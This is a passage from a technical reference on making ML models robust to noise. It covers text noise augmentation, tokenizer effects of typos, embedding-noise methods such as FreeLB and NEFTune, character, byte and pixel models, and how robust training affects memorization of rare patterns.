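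Randomized smoothing makes sense when a user needs a guarantee against small changes and can accept lower accuracy on clean images and many model runs per image. It is seldom the right choice for natural noise alone. Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders suit systems that face attackers. A developer who wants one for blurred or grainy photographs should first compare it with the original CLIP on them.

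## Training text models for misspelled and garbled input

Training on noisy copies of the data helps text models much as it helps image models. But most text models receive tokens rather than letters, so a typo that readers barely notice can change a large part of the input.

### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

A tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits other words into shorter pieces. One common kind picks the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of a word, then does the same with the remaining letters. If its vocabulary contains "the", "film", "was" and "wonderful", along with the pieces "won", "dre" and "ful", it turns "the film was wonderful" into four tokens. If the writer swaps two letters and types "wondreful", the tokenizer splits that word into "won", "dre" and "ful". A model that learned to treat "wonderful" as praise now receives three pieces that rarely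 appeared together in its training data, including "won", which usually refers to winning.

Token-edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. This typo takes one replacement and two insertions, for a distance of three. Deleting "wonderful" is only one edit, although it removes the point of the sentence.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured the same effect in real tokenizers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Changing one character caused 2.7 to 3.7 token edits, and dropping one word caused 1.0 to 1.7. They then changed 10% of the characters or dropped 10% of the words, and divided the number of token edits by the length of the clean sequence.

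| Tokenizer | 10% of words dropped | 10% of characters changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The six- to tenfold ratio compares character noise with word dropout at equal percentages, not per edit. Part of the ratio arises because character noise affects more words. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a $1-0.9^5=41\%$ chance of containing an error, so character noise damages about four times as many words as 10% word dropout removes. Splitting accounts for roughly another factor of two.

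Changing characters also damages the output more than removing words does. Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The models kept 87% to 89% of their score for judging similarity when 10% of words were missing, but 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were changed.

To check that splitting was responsible, the researchers changed the same share of characters in runs of 12 instead of one at a time, which concentrated the damage in fewer words. The number of token edits fell by half, and the differences between models shrank, as one would expect if each tokenizer splits damaged words in its own way. Token edits do not explain everything, however, because for the same number of edits, a missing word moved a sentence's vector about three times as far as a misspelled one, presumably because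 the missing word's meaning is lost.

### Noise augmentation for text

The developer first chooses operators, the rules by which a program damages the text:

- Typing errors replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, or drop, double or swap letters.
- Scanning errors confuse characters of similar shape, such as "rn" and "m".
- Transcription errors replace a word with one that sounds like it, or lose it altogether.
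- Informal writing leaves out capitals, punctuation or accents.
- Grammatical errors use the wrong article, preposition or noun ending.

The program that adds noise to the training text must keep each example's label correct. A rule that deletes words at random will eventually delete "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning and make its label wrong. If the task is to label individual words, the program must also keep each label aligned with its word when it inserts or removes text.

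The next choice is the noise rate, which can be measured per word or per character. By the calculation above, a character rate of 2% damages about 10% of five-letter words, and a rate of 30% damages 83%. A developer who reads "10% noise" in a paper and applies it to characters instead of words will train on much more heavily damaged text than intended.

The last choice is what share of the training examples to damage. For classifiers and sentence-embedding models, the experiments below that report a share damaged half of the examples. As with images, generating new errors each time the program loads an example keeps the model from memorizing particular misspellings.

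The consistency losses of AugMix and TRADES carry over to text, with a misspelled copy in place of the altered image. For sentence-embedding models, the usual training loss can do the same job. Let $u$ be the embedding of a sentence, $\tilde{u}$ that of its misspelled copy and $v_j$ those of other sentences. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u,\tilde{u})/\tau)}{\exp(\cos(u,\tilde{u})/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(\cos(u,v_j)/\tau)},$$

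where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and less similar sentences. Suppose that $\tau=0.05$ and there is one other sentence, with a similarity of 0.8. If the misspelled copy has a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.13. If the typo lowers that similarity to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. The model can reduce it by keeping a sentence closer to its own misspelled copy than to any other sentence.

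Tao and colleagues trained a version of BERT this way, using misspelled copies for half of the pairs. With 10% of characters changed, the model kept 59% of its similarity score on clean text, compared with 52% for the same model trained without misspellings. Its performance on clean text fell slightly. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors slowed the decline under character noise just as well and preserved the model's tolerance of missing words.

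### Early results from machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2018), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, showed that training on one kind of text noise can prepare a model poorly for another. They translated French, German and Czech into English after altering the source text with keyboard slips, swapped letters, scrambled letters or real errors from collections of corrected writing. Models translated the altered text poorly, even when they processed characters instead of larger units. A model trained on scrambled letters could handle that noise but not real human errors. Training on several kinds of noise at once helped models handle a wider range of errors.

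Karpukhin and colleagues had better results in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). They trained models on text with a modest number of letters randomly deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped, then tested them on misspellings that Wikipedia editors had corrected. These models translated the misspelled text much better than models trained on clean text, although they had not been trained on real errors, and they were no worse on clean text.

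The two findings are compatible because a balanced mixture of small slips resembles people's mistakes more closely than scrambling does. Belinkov and Bisk's test was also severe, because they replaced every word for which they had a recorded error. A developer without examples of real errors can therefore start with a mild mixture, but should collect some real errors for the final test.

### Stable output and accurate answers

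Newer experiments with large language models show why developers need to measure accuracy as well as stability. Tao and colleagues trained several open models further on noisy text, then compared each model's next-token probabilities after clean and misspelled input. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which AugMix's consistency loss applies to three sets of probabilities instead of two. For two sets, it ranges from 0, when they are identical, to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With 10% of characters changed, training on character noise reduced the average divergence from 0.30 to 0.17.

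Training on text with missing words also reduced it to 0.17, so the gain was not specific to misspellings. Part of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the noise. A comparison with models that received the same extra training on clean text would show whether it does.

In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two models to sort news stories into four topics and to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with character noise.

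| Model and task | Clean text | 10% of characters changed | 30% of characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news | 67% → 68% | 67% → 69% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reviews | 90% → 87% | 79% → 77% | 57% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 76% → 72% | 76% → 73% | 61% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reviews | 91% → 91% | 83% → 88% | 55% → 74% |

Tao and colleagues say clean accuracy was preserved, but that fits only two of the four rows. In the other two, it fell by three or four points, and accuracy at the 10% rate also fell. Noise training helped in all four rows only when 30% of the characters were wrong, and few users make that many errors. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since accuracy occasionally rose slightly as the text got worse.

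Training settings can matter as much as the noise. In another test, fine-tuning the last four layers of already trained models on misspelled text seemed to make them more stable, but their task accuracy fell to nearly zero. With a learning rate one tenth as large, the models kept their accuracy on clean text but the gains were small, so ranking by stability alone would have put the models with near-zero accuracy first.

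### Typing errors, grammar and speech transcripts

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tests noise augmentation on ordinary typing errors. It mainly studies Laya, an open model that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers and gives a probability for each answer. Brom fine-tuned Laya on requests to a digital assistant, with and without noise. In the noisy version, a randomly chosen operator altered half of the training requests. The operators were keyboard typos, swapped neighbouring words, missing capitals and punctuation, missing accents, and a combination of typos with several of these.

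Noise training raised accuracy on text with the combined noise, in which 10% of the words have typos, by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy on clean text rose by 0.3 points in both languages, with 95% intervals that rule out a loss of more than about 0.2. Before noise training, the noise lowered Portuguese accuracy by only about 3.4 points, from 96.4% to 93.0%. Noise training raised it to 94.6%, recovering nearly half of the loss.

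These gains are small compared with those in the image experiments, but they needed no extra labels. Brom calls the runs exploratory. The test noise also came from the same operators as the training noise, so the result does not show how the model would handle other kinds of errors.

In translation, fine-tuning on grammatical errors can almost eliminate the effect of the same errors at test time. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) added one error to each sentence of European Parliament speeches where possible, by changing an article, a preposition or the number of a noun. They fine-tuned four translation models on each type of error, and also on the same sentences without errors to measure how much of the gain comes from training on parliamentary speech. The next table shows how much an error lowers the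 quality of English-to-Spanish translation, averaged over the four models, in points of COMET, an automatic score of translation quality. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 76 and 79 on clean text.

| Error | Original models | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Noun number | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Preposition | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

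Fine-tuning on clean text improved the translations, but most of the loss remained. Fine-tuning on text with errors removed nearly all of it for articles and nouns. Scores on clean text were often higher than after clean fine-tuning, and at most 0.07 points lower. Issam and colleagues found that training only the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, worked about as well as training the whole model.

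In the models fine-tuned on errors, the encoder's representation of the wrong word moved closer to that of the correct word with each layer, until the two were nearly the same. The encoder therefore corrects the error internally. This helps when the writer has made a mistake, but it could be a problem when the altered sentence also makes sense. For example, changing "the committee approved the report" to "the committee approved the reports" changes the meaning but keeps the grammar correct. A model that corrects every such noun would mistranslate writers who meant what they wrote, and an average score over many sentences might not reveal this.

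Errors from speech recognition are harder to imitate because they depend on sound, so Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) used real ones in *Beyond Clean Text*. They collected automatic transcripts of Bangla television news and had people mark the words that report an event, such as an arrest or a flood, and label the event's type. BERT-style models fine-tuned on newspaper text did better than large language models on clean sentences, but their performance fell much more on noisy text. Adding the transcripts to the training data narrowed this gap considerably and helped the BERT-style models most.

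Some of that benefit may come from having more data. The combined training and validation set had 8,209 sentences, against 4,504 from newspapers alone. Real transcripts also take more work to prepare than simulated errors. Two people had to label each sentence, and the team discarded about 18% of the sentences in quality control. The extra work may still be worthwhile for a system that will process speech, since the errors in real transcripts include dialect forms and similar-sounding words that a keyboard simulation leaves out.

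### When noise removes a useful clue

Brom's tests on Portuguese news show how training on noise can produce a better model even when it lowers accuracy on clean text. Laya learned to tell fake articles from real ones with 98.3% accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 34 points when Brom removed the punctuation. The fake articles in this collection contained more quotation marks, exclamation marks and full stops, and a simple model that used only such surface features was about 81% accurate.

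Brom then fine-tuned Laya on articles without punctuation or capitals. Accuracy on the original articles fell by about seven points to 90.9%, while accuracy on stripped ones rose from 60.6% to 93.1%. By the break-even formula for images, the change reduces errors if more than about 19% of articles arrive without punctuation and capitals. That threshold could be lower outside this dataset, because the lost accuracy came partly from fake articles' overuse of exclamation marks, which other publishers of fake news may not share.

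Training on a mixture of intact and stripped articles might have kept more of the original accuracy. It would also have let the model keep relying on punctuation when present, which may or may not be desirable, depending on whether the developer expects punctuation to remain a reliable clue.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of letters

The gradient-based attacks of the previous section are awkward to apply to text because a letter can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers often perturb the embeddings instead, which are the vectors a language model converts its tokens into as its first step.

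*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) adapts adversarial training to text by searching for the most damaging small change to the embeddings, using the same repeated steps as for images. At each step it also collects the gradient for the model's weights, and at the end it updates the weights with the average. The method is named for these extra gradients, which add almost no computation because they are computed in the same pass as the change. On a collection of language-understanding tests with clean inputs, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and the score of its stronger successor, RoBERTa, from 88.5 to 88.8.

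NEFTune, from Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), is simpler. It adds random noise to the embeddings while a language model learns to follow instructions:

$$\tilde{E}=E+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,U,$$

where $E$ holds the embeddings of $L$ tokens with $d$ values each, every entry of $U$ is a random number between $-1$ and $1$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha=5$, 100 tokens and 4,096 values per token, no value moves by more than 0.008. Dividing by $\sqrt{Ld}$ keeps the total size of the noise at about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$ however long the text is.

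In NEFTune's best-known result, another language model, acting as judge, preferred a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's answers to those of a reference system 65% of the time, up from about 30%. This is not a gain in accuracy. Scores on tests of knowledge hardly changed, and the answers became longer, which such judges tend to like.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy for images, but FreeLB raised it for text, most likely because it reduced overfitting. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, and a large model can memorize their exact wording. Noise makes that harder, and Bishop argued that small noise also acts as a penalty on sharp changes in the output. The NEFTune experiments are consistent with this explanation, since the noise raised the loss on the training examples and slightly lowered it on new ones.

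A second reason may be that real text inputs lie at separate points. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no token, so a model can give steady answers around each token without losing any distinction between real sentences. Any number of other possible photographs can lie between two photographs, so limiting how fast a model's output changes may make some of them harder to tell apart. This explanation is plausible but harder to test.

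Embedding noise is a poor imitation of typos. Misspelling "wonderful" as "wondreful" replaces one vector with three others and shifts every token after it, whereas embedding noise only moves each vector by a small amount. Neither FreeLB's main results nor NEFTune's include accuracy on misspelled text, so their gains on clean text are not evidence that they help with typos.

### Noise-stability regularization

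A more recent method also rewards a model for steady output. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (February 2026) borrows a measure from the mathematical study of yes-or-no functions. Let $x$ be a random input and $y$ a partly altered copy whose correlation with $x$ is $\rho$. For inputs with a standard normal distribution,

$$y=\rho x+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z,$$

where $z$ is fresh noise from the same distribution. The noise stability of a function $f$ is

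$$\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)f(y)\right].$$

For example, suppose that every input value is $+1$ or $-1$, and that $y$ keeps each value with probability $\rho$ and draws a new one otherwise. A function that returns a single input value has a stability of $\rho$, while one that multiplies $k$ values together has a stability of $\rho^k$, because redrawing any one of them makes the product random. With $\rho=0.9$, the stability is 0.9 for one value but about 0.35 for ten. Stable functions therefore tend to be simple ones that depend on few inputs or combine them so that changing one has little effect on the output.

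The regularizer adds a term to the training objective that favours high stability. In the paper's experiments, models trained with it learned artificial algorithmic tasks and next-token prediction in fewer steps. On the algorithmic tasks, they also moved sooner from memorizing their examples to solving new ones. These gains in training speed are useful, but they do not directly measure accuracy on corrupted text.

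Greater stability also may not help a model handle misspelled text. A function that always returns $+1$ is as stable as possible but useless, much like the image encoder that gave nearly every photograph the same embedding. The definition of stability also compares two inputs with the same number of values, whereas a typo often changes the number of tokens. Developers could easily test the method on misspelled text, but they should not assume it works there until someone has.

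### Models that read characters, bytes or pixels

If splitting words causes much of the damage, a model that never splits them should be affected less. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads text as bytes, the numbers computers use to store characters. In English, swapping two letters changes two bytes and leaves the rest in place. Xue and colleagues found that ByT5 tolerated several kinds of artificial text noise much better than a similar model with a tokenizer.

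Tao and colleagues compared CANINE, a model that reads characters, with three token-based models after giving all four the same extra training. With 10% of characters changed, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were missing, the four did about equally well. This supports the explanation that misspellings hurt token-based models by changing how words are split, although differences in the models' initial training could account for part of the gap.

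Reading text as bytes makes the input longer. In the earlier example, "The film was wonderful" is four tokens but 22 bytes. A standard language model compares each unit with every unit in the input, so the number of comparisons rises from 16 to 484. Designers can shorten the sequence after the first few layers, as CANINE does, but this makes the model more complicated.

PIXEL needs no vocabulary because it turns text into an image and reads it in small patches. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* fine-tuned PIXEL, BERT and RoBERTa on 24,000 clean examples each, then compared them on film reviews and on sentence pairs. The test typos came from MulTypo, the program used for the multilingual comparison earlier in this reference.

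| Accuracy on clean text, then with 40% typos | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3% / 73.5% | 76.2% / 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 93.9% / 86.1% | 83.2% / 67.2% |
| PIXEL | 85.5% / 82.6% | 62.2% / 57.8% |

At this typo rate, BERT's input grew by about 30% because the tokenizer split so many words, while the number of patches in PIXEL's input barely changed. BERT lost about 18 or 19 points on each task, and PIXEL lost only three or four. This put PIXEL well ahead on film reviews, where BERT had still led by 84.2% to 81.7% at a 20% typo rate. On sentence pairs, the two models were still level at 40%.

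RoBERTa, which reads tokens as BERT does but had much more extensive initial training, was more accurate than PIXEL in every column. For a user, that higher accuracy matters more than PIXEL's smaller drop. RoBERTa had not been trained on typos in this comparison, so adding noise to its training would be the obvious next step before giving up tokens.

PIXEL is also hard to fine-tune. With a learning rate of 0.00004, nine of ten runs learned a sentence-pair task. At 0.00005 none did, while BERT succeeded in all 60 runs across six learning rates. In a longer comparison, three of PIXEL's ten runs never scored much above chance, and the successful ones needed a median of 21 passes through the data to reach their best score, compared with three for BERT. A developer who stopped after the usual few passes might conclude that PIXEL could not do the task.

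PIXEL also needs more labelled examples than BERT. With 2,000 film reviews, PIXEL reached 65.9% and BERT 89.9%. Quadrupling the number of reviews raised PIXEL by 12 points and BERT by two. One remedy is to fine-tune PIXEL on a different language task first. In a test on sentence pairs, ten out of ten runs succeeded with a version that had already learned to recognize paraphrases, compared with one out of ten with the original. The test used two random starting points chosen because they had failed before.

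### Choosing between training, correction and a new input unit

If a developer can retrain the model, noise augmentation is usually the first thing to try. It adds no step when the model is in use, and the results for Laya suggest that adding realistic typing errors to half of the training examples may not reduce accuracy on clean text. The news and review results show that this is not guaranteed. The developer should compare the noise-trained model with one given the same amount of training on clean text, testing both at the error rate that users produce.

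Correcting the text first makes sense when the developer can't retrain the model, as when it is available only as a paid service. The word recognizer of Pruthi and colleagues recovered much of the accuracy that BERT lost to deliberately chosen misspellings. Character errors badly degrade search systems built on sentence embeddings. Tao and colleagues expect correction to help most in these systems, but they did not test this.

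A corrector also makes mistakes of its own. Suppose that it repairs a share $s$ of the misspelled words and wrongly changes a share $w$ of the correct ones. It reduces the number of wrong words only if the share of misspelled words in the text is above

$$\frac{w}{w+s}.$$

A corrector that fixes 80% of misspelled words ($s=0.8$) and wrongly changes 1% of correct ones ($w=0.01$) reduces errors only if more than 1.2% of the words are misspelled. In 1,000 words with 50 misspelled, it leaves about 20 wrong words. With only five misspelled, it leaves about 11, more than double the original number. Its wrong changes will tend to fall on names, technical terms and dialect words missing from its dictionary, so the developer should read a sample of its changes to clean text.

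Changing the input unit is the most drastic option, because it means starting from a different pretrained model, often a weaker one. Character or byte models are worth considering when heavy misspelling is normal, the texts are short and a suitable pretrained model exists. The evidence does not yet justify using pixel models for English text when typos are the only problem.

Some systems act alone when they are confident and otherwise ask a person. The examples used to set their confidence thresholds should also contain the same errors as users' messages. Brom chose thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of the decisions Laya made alone would be right. With typos or combined noise, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on those decisions fell below 95% in 11 of 12 test conditions. Even a very confident answer could change because of one typo. Changing "open temperature" to "open temprature"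 made the model classify a weather request as a request for music, although it had given the right answer a probability of 0.9993 before the typo.

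## Why robust training can lose rare patterns

The methods described so far make a model's output change less when its input changes a little. That helps with noise, but it may also stop the model from treating an unusual input differently from the common inputs it resembles. The usual argument is that some patterns are so rare in the training data that a model can learn them only by memorizing individual examples. Robust training suppresses this memorization, so the model misclassifies new inputs with those patterns.

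There is good evidence that memorizing single examples helps models with new images that resemble them. The evidence that robust training prevents this memorization is mixed, and some adversarially trained networks memorize nearly all of their training examples.

### Why memorizing one example can help

Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model often needs to memorize to come close to the best possible accuracy. In his account, a dataset is a mixture of subpopulations, such as an unusual breed of cat or a car seen from above. A few are common and many are rare, and a model can't recognize a subpopulation until it has seen an example of it.

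In such a dataset, many subpopulations appear only once. The training procedure cannot distinguish a lone odd example of a pattern that will come up again from an outlier or a labelling mistake. But memorizing a useless example mainly affects inputs close to it, while failing to memorize a useful one can cause errors across its whole subpopulation. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images are the only examples of their subpopulations, and each of these subpopulations accounts for one in 50,000 new images. A model that memorizes none of them could lose up to ten percentage points of accuracy.

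Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested this account on real images. For a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ and a dataset $S$, the memorization score of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A},S,i)=\mathbb{P}_{h\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S)}\left[h(x_i)=y_i\right]-\mathbb{P}_{h\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})}\left[h(x_i)=y_i\right],$$

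where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example and $h$ is a trained model. The probabilities cover the randomness of training. If 98% of networks classify an image correctly when they trained on it and 20% do when they didn't, its score is 0.78. An ordinary image scores close to zero because the network gets it right either way.

Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, because leaving out each image separately would take millions of training runs. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it. About 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points.

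They also measured how much each training image affected accuracy on each test image. For 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, a memorized training image of the same class raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had such an effect, and in most cases the two images looked alike.

These figures support the claim that single examples matter. They also suggest that a network's accuracy on the whole test set would fall by 0.4 to 2.6 points if it stopped memorizing the training images behind those 1,298 test images. Weaker effects that Feldman and Zhang did not count would add to this loss.

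### A rare cluster that is best ignored under noise

A one-dimensional example shows how noise can make giving up a rare pattern the best choice. Class A has 49% of the data at −2 and a rare 1% at 3. Class B has the other 50% at 2. Without noise, a classifier can classify every point correctly by assigning values near 3 to A.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input. For each noisy value, the best classifier picks the class that produces it more often. The main cluster of A is too far from 3 to matter, so B wins at 3 when

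$$0.50\,e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}>0.01,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \sigma>\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln 50}}\approx0.36.$$

The boundary between B and the rare cluster lies at $2.5+\sigma^2\ln 50$, so it moves to the right as the noise grows.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Boundary | Class given to the clean point 3 | Noisy accuracy on the rare cluster | Noisy accuracy on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.66 | A | 96% | 99.9% |
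| 0.3 | 2.85 | A | 69% | 99.6% |
| 0.4 | 3.13 | B | 38% | 99.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.48 | B | 17% | 99.1% |

Misclassifying the rare point gives the best average accuracy on noisy inputs. At $\sigma=0.5$, the best classifier misclassifies 0.9% of noisy inputs. A classifier with its boundary at the midpoint, 2.5, would classify the clean rare point correctly but misclassify 8.1% of noisy inputs, because many noisy copies from B land beyond 2.5. A larger model or more data from the same distribution would not help, because the classifier is already optimal for its objective. To get the rare point right, the developer would have to use less noise or give the rare cluster more weight.

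A less rare pattern survives more noise. If the cluster at 3 has 10% of the data and the one at −2 has 40%, the limit rises to $1/\sqrt{2\ln 5}$, or about 0.56. More generally, if the nearest cluster of another class is $D$ away and $r$ times as common, the limit is

$$\sigma=\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\ln r}}.$$

Distance therefore matters more than rarity. Moving the original 1% cluster from 3 to 6 raises the limit fourfold, to about 1.43.

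When some training inputs stay clean, the exact value 3 occurs only in class A, so the best rule assigns 3 to A even when it assigns the noisy values around it to B. But a network would have to memorize a very narrow exception to follow this rule.

Resistance to attacks has a different limit, which doesn't depend on how rare a pattern is. If an attacker can move each point by less than 0.5, a boundary at 2.5 protects both clusters, however rare one of them is. If the attacker can move points by 0.5 or more, no classifier can protect both, and giving up the rare cluster, with 1% of the data, causes fewer errors than giving up the other, with 50%. In the CIFAR-10 images that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured, the classes were far enough apart that a network could, in principle, resist the usual attacks without giving up any rare images.

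### What adversarially trained networks skip

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, explain why resisting attacks can conflict with memorization. A network that memorizes a mislabelled image gives the wrong answer for that image, and an attacker can push nearby images of the correct class towards it. Even a few wrong labels can therefore make many images vulnerable.

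They prove a version of this for data that form clusters, each containing a single class. Suppose there are 100 equally common clusters, each fits inside a ball of radius $\rho$, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every cluster contains a mislabelled example. Any classifier that fits all the labels then makes an error within a distance of $2\rho$ of every input. A correctly labelled image can have a similar effect if it lies among images of another class.

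In one experiment, Sanyal and colleagues randomized 15% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomized labels. If the training set had the usual 60,000 images, about 9,000 had randomized labels, and the network still fitted nearly nine in ten of those labels.

Sanyal and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 training images that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained network misclassified. These images had higher memorization scores than the average for their class. Some looked unlike the rest of the training set but closely resembled test images that the adversarially trained network also misclassified. The researchers found these matches by hand, so the matches illustrate the effect but do not establish how common it is.

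We would expect any procedure that fits its training data less well to skip high-scoring images, since the hardest images are usually the first it fails to fit. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary network stopped at the same training accuracy as the robustly trained one. Sanyal and colleagues themselves found, in a simple experiment with noisy copies of two digits, that ordinary training fitted the correctly labelled examples well before the mislabelled ones.

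They demonstrated the idea more clearly with artificial data in the plane. The data filled non-overlapping circles of different sizes, and every point in a circle had the same label. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly, but their decision boundaries ran very close to many of them. Adversarially trained networks kept their boundaries farther from the large circles but misclassified the small ones. The small circles had fewer examples but also took up less space, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of size.

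Their results for ResNet-50 at three attack strengths suggest that lost memorization explains only part of the accuracy loss. The radius is a straight-line distance, and both accuracies are measured on clean images.

| Attack radius in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.7 points |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.5 points |
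| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.4 points |

The average memorization score over a training set is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy, because an image left out of training is as new to the network as a test image. The ordinary network's average score was therefore only about 0.05, or 5 percentage points, but training against the strongest attack lowered test accuracy by 13.6 points. Most of that drop probably has a cause other than lost memorization, since the network trained this way also failed to fit 14% of its training images. Lost memorization could more plausibly explain the 2.5-point drop at the smaller radius.

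### Adversarially trained networks that memorize

Adversarial training does not always prevent memorization. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel value. They called a training image atypical if its memorization score was above 0.15, as it was for about 40% of the images. They called a test image atypical if it depended strongly on one of these training images.

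Both networks learned almost all the atypical training images in their clean form. Under attack, the smaller network, ResNet-18, still classified about 80% of them correctly, and the larger one nearly all. As training went on, clean accuracy on atypical test images rose to nearly 40%, but accuracy under attack stayed at about 10%. Memorizing the rare examples helped the networks classify similar clean images but not attacked ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that robustness requires more data than clean accuracy, and that one or a few examples of a rare pattern are too few to achieve it.

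By the same rough measure as before, ResNet-18 memorized a great deal. It classified over 99% of its clean training images correctly but only 57% of the test images, a gap of more than 40 points. In tests by Siedel and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 73.9% on CIFAR-100, so its gap was at most about 26 points. The networks and settings differ, but the comparison gives no sign that adversarial training reduces memorization overall.

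In robust training, memorizing atypical images also made the network less accurate on typical ones. When Xu and colleagues removed all the atypical images from the training set, ResNet-18 scored 92% on typical test images and 52% under attack. With all of them included, it scored 85% and 44%. Ordinary training showed no such drop. The researchers think the harm comes from images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that must give the same answer for every image similar to that one may start to call apples plates. Xu and colleagues later used this idea to design a training method that skips only the harmful examples.

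Much of the disagreement with Sanyal and colleagues may come from when training stopped. Their network at the largest radius had fitted only 86% of its training images. Developers often stop adversarial training early because accuracy under attack tends to fall late in training. But in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, accuracy on clean atypical images was still rising at that stage. Stopping early could therefore lose rare patterns that the same method would have learned with longer training.

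### How smoothing removes small regions

A network may recognize a memorized example by giving its class a small region of inputs surrounded by another class. Randomized smoothing tends to remove such regions. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if a class's decision region fits inside a ball of radius $R$, the region vanishes when

$$\sigma>R\sqrt{\frac{c}{d}},$$

where $c$ is the number of classes and $d$ the number of input values.

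On CIFAR-10, with 10 classes and 3,072 input values, noise of $\sigma=0.25$ removes any such region that fits inside a ball of radius 4.4. Much larger regions can vanish too, because noise of this strength moves nearly every copy of an image by about 13.9. A ball with a radius much smaller than that contains hardly any noisy copies, even of the image at its centre. Regions that extend indefinitely in some direction don't vanish, but narrow ones shrink.

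The theorem concerns the shape of regions, not the number of examples in them. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, yet accuracy under smoothing varies widely between classes. At $\sigma=0.12$, accuracy was 67% for cats and 92% for cars. At $\sigma=1.00$, it was 22% for cats and 68% for ships. Applying the theorem to rare patterns is therefore an inference, and it holds only if networks store those patterns in compact regions.

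Training on noisy images enlarges compact regions and offsets some of the shrinkage, but the size of this effect is hard to control. At $\sigma=0.25$, using ten noisy copies of each image per training step instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68%. Using 50 copies lowered it to 48%.

### Very heavy noise leaves only class averages

At extreme noise levels, a network may lose every pattern that differs from its class average. Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the rule that a network approaches as its training images turn into pure noise. With $\bar{x}^{(i)}$ for the average clean image of class $i$ and $\bar{x}$ for the average of all training images, the network chooses

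$$\arg\max_i\;\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}x_k\left(\bar{x}^{(i)}_k-\bar{x}_k\right).$$

Training inputs that are pure noise are all statistically alike, so they give the network no basis for treating any of them differently. When each input keeps a little of its original image, the first useful information to emerge is how well a test image matches each class's average.

The derivation assumes an infinitely wide, fully connected network trained with squared error, correct labels, and noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. The main version also assumes equal class sizes, which the researchers relax in an appendix. The derivation is an approximation that keeps only the largest terms, not a full proof. In experiments with networks of finite width, the rule closely matched the results when at least about 90% of the pixels were random, and was less accurate below that.

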